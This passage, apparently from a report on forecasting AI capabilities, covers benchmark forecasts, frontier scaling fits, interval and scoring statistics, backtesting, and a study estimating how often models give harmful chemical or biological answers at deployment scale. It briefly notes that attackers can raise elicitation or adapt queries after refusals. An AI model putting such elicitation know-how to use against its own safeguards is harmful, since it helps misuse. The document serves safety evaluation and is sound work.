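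An outsider can forecast agent test scores from Elo ratings without knowing anything about a developer's training run. Many models have an Elo rating but few have taken any given agent test, so the forecaster can estimate the trend over time from all the rated models and use the few tested ones only to convert ratings into scores. That conversion is the weak step, because Elo ratings reflect which answers people prefer in conversation, which may have little to do with whether a model can repair a large program. The backtest could not settle this, since its leaderboard consisted of tests such as science questions, mathematics problems and following instructions, with no agent tasks.

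In February 2025 the researchers forecast how AI agents would score on three benchmarks at the beginning of 2026. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from public software projects, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. For SWE-bench Verified they made separate forecasts for general-purpose agents with little elicitation and for the best agents anyone would build.

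| Forecast for the beginning of 2026 | Predicted | Reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, low elicitation | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides the outcomes for the best SWE-bench agents and for RE-Bench. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set the SWE-bench record, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. The closest match for the low-elicitation forecast is the comparison on SWE-bench's own website, which runs every model in the same simple loop with command-line access and no special tools. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported that Claude Opus 4.5 led this comparison with 76.8%.

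The forecast for the best agents was good. It was too high for January, but *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, an online discussion of Anthropic's next large model, reports a score of 93.9% for that model in April, so the best score passed 87% at most about three months late. Progress was uneven, though. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 80.8%, no better than its predecessor.

The low-elicitation forecast was poor, and it erred in the dangerous direction by underestimating capability. Pimpale and colleagues expected a simple agent to reach 90% only in January 2028. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with the same kind of simple loop by 1 September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 16 months ahead of the forecast. The researchers had expected elaborate scaffolding to add 33 points at the start of 2026, but it added about four, probably because developers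 were by then training models to reason at length and use tools by themselves, which provided much of the benefit that scaffolding used to add. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored recent gains from extra computation at the time of use, and some of them thought the forecasts too conservative for that reason. The 76.8% result used a high reasoning setting, so it is "low elicitation" only in the sense that the software was simple. But an attacker can choose that setting too, without building anything.

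The RE-Bench forecast was also too low, though by how much is unclear. Cotra explains that a score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company left out two of the seven tasks because they required internet access. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five and, on most of them, counted the best attempt. An average over all seven tasks with fewer attempts could have been much lower. Google also concluded that the result was "substantially below" the level at which it would issue an early warning about automated AI research, so even a correct forecast of this score would have been little help in judging when the company's threshold was near.

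Cybench results depend just as much on how the tester runs the benchmark. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% on 39 of the 40 tasks. According to *Cybench*, a summary of Anthropic's results, the same model scored 89% on the 35 tasks that the company used later. A difference of four tasks could therefore put a forecast off by seven points. Opus 4.6 solved all 35 tasks on every attempt, so the benchmark was saturated by then.

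### Forecasting the upper range of scores

The methods described so far predict a typical score for a given level of capability, or the leading model's score at a given date. For safety, it is often more useful to predict the best performance someone could get from a model of a given size. Anyone can fine-tune an open model after its release, and most people who do get mediocre results, so their average score would badly understate what a capable team could achieve.

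Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the upper range directly. They combined about 5,000 existing results for open models with more than 2,000 new ones, and related each model's score after post-training to the compute used to pre-train the model it was built on. For each of six benchmarks they fitted

*q* = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* + *bz*)))

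where *z* is the logarithm of pre-training compute and *q* is the score that 98% of models with that compute should stay at or below. The constant *y*₀ is the floor of the curve, *y*₀ + *L* is its ceiling, and *a* and *b* set its position and steepness. An ordinary fit treats points above and below the curve alike and so runs through the middle of them. Zhang and colleagues made a point above the curve count 49 times as much as one equally far below it (0.98 against 0.02), which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the points lie above it.

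The curve follows the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute rather than the highest score, because the highest score depends on how many models people happened to build and can come from a single suspicious result. One fine-tuned version of a Llama model with a billion parameters scored 83% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while the next best version scored 36%. The outlier's name began with "Benchmaxx", which suggests that its maker had optimised it for benchmarks. Ignoring the top 2% is a problem for a safety team, however, because 100 of every 5,000 models would lie above the curve, and an attacker needs only one that really has the ability.

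To see whether the boundary was stable, the researchers divided the leaderboard results into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each period and checked it against the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Moved somewhat at first |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
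| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Rose |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

"Stable" here means that the share of newer models at or below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. This standard is looser than it sounds, because at 96% twice as many models exceed the curve as intended. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with only 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The researchers checked each curve only over the range of compute that both periods covered, so their result shows that a boundary for models of familiar sizes usually lasted about three months, but doesn't show that it can be extended to much larger models.

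A longer check used 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that had never been on the leaderboard. On most benchmarks, nearly all the best results still fell below the old boundary. Mathematics was again the main exception, and the boundary there rose mostly for models with a lot of compute.

The change is much larger when models are grouped by number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end on hard mathematics, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Longer training may explain part of this, since a model with a fixed number of parameters can use more compute by learning from more text. Post-training also plays a much larger role in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro. Models that had only been pre-trained were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on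 mathematics and instruction-following.

This matters for rules that exempt small models from testing, because such rules rely on those models' abilities staying limited. That assumption looks safer for abilities that depend on a large store of knowledge than for those that developers can train by checking answers automatically. Finding and exploiting software flaws can probably be trained this way, as mathematics can, although none of the six benchmarks measures it.

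### What a release date leaves out

Because a release date stands for all the inputs at once, the forecaster can't adjust for a change in just one of them. If effective compute has been growing tenfold a year and a chip shortage slows that to threefold, the progress that the trend predicts for the next year will take 2.1 years. The forecaster also can't use release dates to distinguish between two models that come out on the same day, even if one's training run was ten times as large.

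Training compute would distinguish between them, but outsiders often have to guess how much was used. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem only because they measured the general capability of models that already existed.

### Published models are not a random sample

People choose which models to release, which to submit to a leaderboard and which scores to announce. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true boundary could be higher if a better type of recipe is rare or missing from their data. The thousands of leaderboard entries also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Over the four periods, 633 of the entries were versions of a single model, Llama 3 8B, and any weakness or lucky feature of that model would appear in all of them.

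Some developers also train on the test questions or on similar material. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in leading models by comparing their scores on a 2025 mathematics competition and an older set of problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their scores on the older problems predicted, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. With 90 models, the comparison could not rule out a modest effect.

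The most important models missing from public scores are those that companies use internally before releasing them, or never release. If the best internal model is typically four months ahead of the best public one, a trend fitted to release dates will be four months late for risks that begin before release. An outsider can shift the trend earlier to correct for this, but has to guess the lag.

### Uneven profiles

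The share of variation that a component explains indicates how much specialisation a single score leaves out. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, a component that explains 80% of the variation leaves typical errors of about 9 points. Three components that together explain 97% leave errors of about 3.5 points. The percentages come from a very mixed group of models. Ruan and colleagues included models with 1.3 billion parameters and one with 180 billion, so much of what the first component captures is the difference between weak and strong models. Leading models are close together in general capability, so specialisation accounts for a larger share of the differences between them.

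Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared each model's general capability index with separate versions of the index for the two fields. Across most generations, Claude models were better at software than their general index implied and worse at mathematics. The software advantage persisted in recent models, but the mathematics gap may be closing and was less than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Cotra puts the recent growth of the leading index at 15.5 points a year, so one point is a little over three weeks of progress. A model whose software index was five points above its general index would be almost four months ahead of a forecast based on the general index. That might be all the time a safety team had allowed for preparing safeguards against automated hacking.

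Ruan and colleagues found that the specialised components also generally rose with compute within a family of pre-trained models. In the upper range of post-trained models from many developers, however, Zhang and colleagues found that only the first component clearly rose with compute. A developer's choice of training data and reinforcement learning tasks probably determines much of the variation in the other components, and outsiders seldom learn about those choices before the model is released.

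Separate indices for each field would capture a lasting specialisation like Claude's, provided there are enough tests. Epoch AI included only models with at least two benchmarks in each of the two fields, and an index built on two or three tests is more affected by the quirks of each one. For instance, 231 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from one piece of software, the web framework Django. Few tests related to biological weapons or sabotage have published scores for many developers' models, so outsiders often have to use the general index for these risks.

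## Turning a fitted curve into a probability, and scoring it

A fitted curve gives one predicted score for a future model. To turn that score into the probability that the model will pass a threshold, a forecaster also needs to know how much actual scores tend to differ from predicted ones.

Suppose a capability index rises 12 points a year, today's best model lies on the trend line, and a threshold lies 9 points above that model. A developer wants to know whether the model it will have in six months will have crossed the threshold. The trend predicts a gain of 12 × 0.5 = 6 points, which is 3 short. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, then

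chance of crossing = 1 − Φ(3/*σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its centre. With a *σ* of 2 points, the model has to beat the forecast by 1.5 standard deviations, which happens about 7% of the time. With a *σ* of 4 it has to beat it by only 0.75, and the chance is about 23%. Doubling *σ* has the same effect here as keeping it at 2 and raising the trend from 12 to 15 points a year.

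### Confidence bands and prediction intervals

Both values of *σ* can come from the same data. Suppose the forecaster fitted the line to 16 leading models released three months apart, whose scores typically miss it by 3.5 points. The line's own position six months ahead is uncertain, with a standard deviation of

*s* × √(1/*n* + *d*²/*S*) = 3.5 × √(1/16 + 2.375²/21.25) ≈ 2.0

Here *s* is the scatter around the line, *n* is the number of models, *d* is the time in years from the middle of the data to the forecast date, and *S* is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from that middle. A confidence band drawn around a trend line shows only this uncertainty.

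But the next model will miss the line too, as the earlier ones did. A prediction interval, which is meant to contain the next score and not just the line, has to include that scatter:

*s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + *d*²/*S*) ≈ 4.0

The 95% confidence band extends about 4 points either side of the forecast, and the 95% prediction interval extends about 8. A safety team that mistakes the band for the prediction interval will estimate the risk at 7% when it should be 23%.

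Collecting more data makes it a worse mistake to use a confidence interval in place of a prediction interval. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) points out that quadrupling a sample roughly halves the confidence interval but hardly changes the prediction interval. With 64 models over the same period, the confidence interval in the example would shrink from 2.0 to 1.0, but the prediction interval only from 4.0 to 3.6.

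In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomised experiments and found that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the spread of individual outcomes. In two earlier experiments, reported in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and offered to pay more for the treatment than people who saw prediction intervals.

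Published AI forecasts often come with bands that cover only part of the uncertainty. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the first model with a one-month horizon. METR calculated the interval by randomly perturbing its data 10,000 times, and said this left out most of its real uncertainty, which came from future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the same trend with bands that reflect only which models are in the sample, and warns that they exclude uncertainty about METR's tasks.

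### Sources of error

The scatter around a trend line comes partly from real differences between models and partly from noise in the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, report that a model's score can change by 1 to 3 points between runs, and by more than 5 when testers use different software to run the benchmark. Repeating a task adds limited information, because later attempts mostly give the same result as the first. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task in METR's data had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

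The choice of tasks causes more noise. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this choice often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, or about four months of progress each way at METR's recent doubling time. Correcting for noise in the task lengths could also lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Part of this error is common to all models, so METR (2026) considers comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the horizons themselves.

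The fitted parameters are also uncertain, and one standard deviation cannot always describe that uncertainty. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimated when AI would reach various human levels by running the same statistical model ten times. Four of the runs settled on a second solution, which moved the dates by a few months to years. A forecaster who ran the model only once would probably not have known there were two solutions.

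Past data may not be enough to settle which curve to use. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's results: a straight line for ability over time, two curves that bend upward, and one that levels off. All four fit the past equally well, but the levelling curve almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while the others always reach it eventually. METR commented that data from older models might rule out some shapes, but when the author added those models, the four still fit about equally well.

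If the forecast starts from training inputs, the forecaster also has to predict those inputs. Elicitation adds an error that mostly makes forecasts too low, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. Pimpale and colleagues scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple agent, while the best public agent using that model scored 62%. The trend can also change.

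The table shows how some of these errors would change the 23% in the example. The sizes are invented.

| Change to the forecast | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| None (*σ* of 4 points) | 23% |
| A flatter curve predicts a gain of 4 points instead of 6 | 11% |
| A steeper curve predicts a gain of 8 | 40% |
| Uncertain inputs add an independent error of 2 points | 25% |
| Better elicitation adds 2 points | 40% |
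| One chance in ten that progress doubles in speed | 28% |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the extra 2 points for inputs raise *σ* only from 4 to √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5. A 2-point error in a known direction, such as one from elicitation, matters far more because it shifts the whole forecast. A possible change of trend matters most when the forecaster is otherwise confident. With a *σ* of 2, a one-in-ten chance of doubled progress raises the risk from 7% to 15%.

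### Measures of a good forecast

Once the results are in, the simplest check is calibration. A forecaster collects all the events given roughly the same probability and calculates

calibration error = share that happened − stated probability

If 4 of 20 events given a 10% chance happened, the calibration error is 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points. Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell one case from another. If 30% of models cross some threshold, a forecaster who gives every model a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which models need safeguards.

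For forecasts stated as ranges, the equivalent check is coverage:

coverage = results inside their intervals / all results

If 17 of 20 results fall inside their 90% intervals, coverage is 85%. Coverage doesn't measure how far outside the other results fell, or on which side. About 5% of results should fall above a 90% interval and 5% below. If 10% fall above and none below, coverage is still 90%, but results exceed the upper limit twice as often as they should. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) found that AI models used as forecasters tended to set the upper ends of their ranges too low, both in a simulated strategy game and on historical measles data.

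Sharpness measures how precise the forecasts are:

average width = sum of (upper limit − lower limit) / number of forecasts

In the example, the 95% prediction interval is about 16 points wide and the confidence band 8. The band is sharper, meaning narrower, but sharpness is measured without checking the forecast against the results, so scoring by sharpness alone rewards overconfidence. A forecaster should look for the narrowest intervals that still contain the results at the stated rate.

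#### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a measure in 1950 that combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. For yes-or-no events it is

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the model in the example crosses the threshold, the 23% forecast scores (0.23 − 1)² = 0.59 and the 7% forecast 0.86. If it doesn't, they score 0.05 and 0.005. Suppose 23% is the true chance. The 23% forecast then averages 0.177 over many such cases and the 7% forecast averages 0.203, so a forecaster does best by giving an honest probability. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. In any single case, however, the worse forecast has a 77% chance of getting the better score.

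*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) splits the Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part, which measures how well the forecasts tell cases apart. The forecaster who always gives 30% has a calibration part of 0 and a refinement part of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Another forecaster correctly divides the same models into two equal groups with chances of 10% and 50%, which lowers the refinement part to 0.17.

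The Brier score's main weakness for safety is that it barely penalizes errors about rare events. Treating a 1% risk as zero adds only 0.0001 to the expected score, while giving 50% instead of 60% adds a hundred times as much. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the score gives too much weight to questions with a high base rate. The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened, penalizes errors about rare events much more heavily. If a disaster occurs, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% gets a logarithmic score of 6.9 and one who gave it 1% gets 4.6, whereas their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.998 and 0.980.

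The Brier score also treats false alarms and missed warnings alike. Nguyen and Fithian use a score that can weigh them differently. Suppose a developer will act if the stated probability is above a threshold *q*. The penalty is *q* for acting when the event does not happen, and 1 − *q* for failing to act when it does. With *q* at 10%, the developer acts on the 23% forecast but not on the 7% forecast. If the true chance is 23%, the average penalty is 0.77 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08 for the 23% forecast and 0.23 × 0.9 ≈ 0.21 for the 7% forecast. The Brier score is twice the average of this penalty over every *q* from 0 to 1, including many thresholds that no safety team would choose.

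#### The continuous ranked probability score

The Brier score needs a threshold and ignores how far from it the result lands. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole forecast distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the forecast chance that the score will be at most *x*, *y* is the actual score, and the bracket is 1 if *y* ≤ *x* and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up Brier scores for every possible threshold. The result is in index points, and lower is better. For a forecast with no stated uncertainty, it equals the size of the error.

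| Actual score | CRPS with *σ* of 2 | CRPS with *σ* of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 points above | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 points above | 4.9 | 4.0 |

The narrow forecast scores better if the prediction is close and worse if it is off by 3 points or more. But CRPS penalizes a model that is 6 points weaker than expected as much as one that is 6 points stronger, and it weights errors far below the danger threshold as heavily as errors near it. Stretching the capability scale also changes the score. A safety team would do well to report CRPS with a Brier score for the threshold it cares about, and to count separately how often models exceeded the upper limit.

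### Backtesting and its traps

Forecasters can test their methods on past data instead of waiting for new results. In their backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. For the leading models, typical errors ranged from 8.2 percentage points for the best of six methods to 19.7 for the worst. The Elo-based method they chose had an error of 9.5 points.

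Such an error is a better basis for a prediction interval than the scatter around the fitted curve, because it comes from models that were not used to fit the curve. But it reflects only the kinds of surprise that occurred in the test period. The researchers' low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified later missed by 23 points.

A backtest is misleading if it uses information from the future. This can easily happen by accident with capability indices, because adding new models can change the estimated abilities of old ones. Pimpale and colleagues recalculated their general capability score at each step using only the data available by then, and left out the benchmark they were predicting. The choice of questions can also leak information in a less obvious way. Suppose a backtest run in 2026 uses only settled questions, and one asks whether a model will score 90% on some test by 2030.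 The answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another could be inferred in this way.

Backtests can leak more information about the future when the forecaster is an AI model. The model's training data may include events after its official cutoff date, and a search engine restricted to old pages still ranks them using later knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020, they got articles about American politics, although the date had little political meaning before the 2021 attack on the Capitol. People who design backtests have the same problem, because they know which developments turned out to matter.

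A method can also look accurate because the forecaster chose it for fitting past data. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* describes how researchers overstate their findings when they try many analyses and keep the one with the nicest result, especially with small samples and imprecise measurements. Suppose six methods each have a true error of 10 points, and luck makes their backtest errors vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best-looking method will show an error of about 7.5 points on average. *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, by the forecasting tournament company Metaculus, recommends fixing the scoring method before collecting data, because people who already know the results can usually find a scoring method that favours their preferred forecaster.

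A comparison from Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggests the size of the problem. They predict a model's missing benchmark scores from a few known ones. The median error was 3.9 points when they used their full table of scores to choose five benchmarks, and 4.8 points when they predicted 27 newly released models from five scores each, using only data from before each release. Other differences between the two tests may explain part of the gap. Both tests start from some of the model's own scores, so they are easier than forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet.

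METR, like Nguyen and Fithian, checks its curves on families of tasks left out of the fit, so that a curve can't score well just because it was fitted to similar tasks. This tests how well a curve predicts today's models on unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't test its forecasts for next year's models.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a forecaster claims 90% coverage but achieves only 70%, and so misses three times as often as claimed. A forecaster with true 90% coverage would miss five or more of 20 independent forecasts only 4% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level rejects the claim after five or more misses. With 70% coverage, the chance of that many misses is 76%, so the test would fail to detect even this large a shortfall about one time in four.

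| Independent forecasts | Misses needed to reject 90% | Chance of detecting 70% coverage | Chance of detecting 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 35% | 15% |
| 20 | 5 | 76% | 37% |
| 40 | 8 | 94% | 56% |
| 70 | 12 | 99% | 77% |

METR had seven frontier models for its trend from the start of 2024 to the paper's publication in March 2025, or about six a year. At that rate, 20 forecasts of one leading score per model would take more than three years, and by then developers would probably have changed their training methods. A forecaster can learn faster by recording how far each result fell from the forecast instead of just counting misses. If errors follow a bell curve, testing their size raises the chance of detecting 70% coverage from 35% to 59% with seven forecasts, and from 76% to 90% with 20.

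More frequent releases would help less than the numbers suggest, because models are not independent trials. They share developers, training methods and tests, so one surprise can spoil many forecasts at once. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, then *n* forecasts carry about as much information about the average error as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 20 forecasts count as about seven. Forecasts made every month for a year ahead overlap as well, since each shares 11 months with the next.

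Sources can be concentrated in the same way. Most of the results in Costa's audit came from METR, so the audit's 16 sources were equivalent to only 1.85 sources of equal size.

Metaculus handles related questions by giving each of *N* questions in a group a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1). If a forecaster predicts whether a model will pass each of 15 scores on the same test, each question gets a weight of 0.25, so the group counts as 3.75 questions. Metaculus expected a lot of noise in its own tournament even with about 100 weighted questions. One AI forecaster ranked 40th among the bots but first in a comparison with professional forecasters, partly because that comparison left out a question about a music award on which it had done very badly.

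### Rare behaviours at deployment scale

Forecasters can collect far more results when they predict how often an existing model will misbehave. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) tried to predict the risk in a large set of queries from a small set in which the dangerous behaviour might never appear.

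For each test query they estimated the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. They converted it into a score *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), took the ten highest scores, and fitted the line

ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

where 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least *ψ*, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. Extending the line gives the probability to expect from the worst query in a much larger set.

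Suppose the worst query among 100 succeeds with probability *p* = 0.03% (−ln *p* = 8), and the worst among 1,000 succeeds with probability 1.8% (−ln *p* = 4). If −ln *p* keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query among 100,000 will succeed 37% of the time, even though a test of 100 queries would almost certainly have produced no successes.

The total risk can also be high without any such query. The chance of at least one harmful answer is

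1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

With 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, that comes to 63%.

The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, and scored their forecasts against larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Predictions for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so this one tends to overestimate the risk, and more so the further it extrapolates.

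However, the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. For many of these errors, the predicted and actual probabilities were both tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

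This is far better evidence than anyone has for forecasts of the next model's abilities, because the researchers could repeat the experiment thousands of times. But the repetitions shared the same few Claude models and 19 substances, so they are weaker evidence of how the method would work on a new model or another kind of harm. The method gives a single estimate with no interval, and the researchers tested it on query sets at most a thousand times larger than the sample, well short of billions of queries. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did, but an attacker can change the next query after a refusal.

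## How recent forecasts of AI capability turned out

The forecasts described so far mostly came from formulas. People also forecast AI by weighing trends and arguments, and many of their predictions from 2022 to 2026 can now be checked. Most predicted that advances in mathematics and software would come later than they did, sometimes by decades. Company leaders and the best-known scenario of fast progress mostly predicted advances too early.

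The oldest of these forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held in 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's subject experts with its superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews many later forecasts, including a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. AI Digest's survey for 2025 had 421 respondents, and Epoch AI helped to analyse it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who have answered monthly questions since June 2025, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario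 that ends with superhuman AI.

Most forecasts in the table are medians, but the *AI 2027* figure comes from the scenario its writers thought most likely. Stated ranges are in brackets. For LEAP, the range is the middle half of the experts' answers, and for Cotra it is the 20th to 80th percentile.

| Made | Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | XPT experts; superforecasters | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6%; 2.3% | Reached in July 2025 |
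| December 2024 | AI researchers | Year AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2054 | September 2026 |
| Around start of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| | | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| | | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| | | OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| | | Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| | | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
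| | | Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Mid-2025 | LEAP experts; public | FrontierMath, 2030 | 75%; 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Mid-2025 | LEAP experts | AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027; by 2030 | 10% (3–20%); 20% (10–50%) | September 2026 |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026; 2030 | 14%; 33% | At least 33% soon after the survey |
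| January 2026 | Cotra | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours (15–40) | About 12 hours by February |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts; superforecasters; public | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4; 3.5; 3 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May |

### Benchmark scores a year ahead

The AI Digest respondents' forecasts were close to the actual results on most benchmarks. The group expected unusually fast AI progress, and half thought machines would do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But respondents who expected such machines sooner were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later.

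The respondents' worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, the hacking test. Based on the few dozen who gave reasons, Epoch AI thinks many didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would bring them more scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified the respondents were too optimistic, and Epoch AI finds no convincing explanation. Faulty questions probably didn't limit scores to 81%, because the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

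In three of the survey's questions, respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in a given area during 2025. Safety teams have to answer similar questions. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels. The median estimates had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

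Three questions are too few to show much, and the answers depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as its models. Still, the largest error is informative because it involved a judgment about real-world ability. Many respondents doubted that a model could help non-experts make such weapons, although the same people had forecast the best FrontierMath score to within a point.

### Mathematics

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, less than two years after a December 2024 survey and about 28 years earlier than the researchers surveyed had forecast. LEAP's experts were much closer, giving a 60% chance of a solution by 2040, but they also considered one by 2027 unlikely. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel, put the chance of a solution by 2027 at 7%.

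Many LEAP members with low forecasts noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes began. At that rate, the chance of another solution is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the experts' median forecasts. In effect, the median expert expected AI to solve the problems at about the same rate as mathematicians had without it.

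Opponents of this view gave higher figures because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and expected the result within a year or a year and a half. Members with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate promotion. One of them cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Hassabis's forecast was about two months too early, and a different company solved the problem.

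Some panel members also gave low forecasts because they doubted what models could do. One mathematician wrote that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others thought that language models could only recombine patterns and would need a new design to produce deep ideas. The 2026 result is strong evidence against that view. Some forecasts were low because of the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication. Many members thought this made an award by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible.

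On FrontierMath, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% nine months later. Only 23% of LEAP's experts had expected it to reach 90% by 2030. Todd's forecast of 97% for 2030 was far above those of most of the panel, but still about three years too late.

### Programming and time horizons

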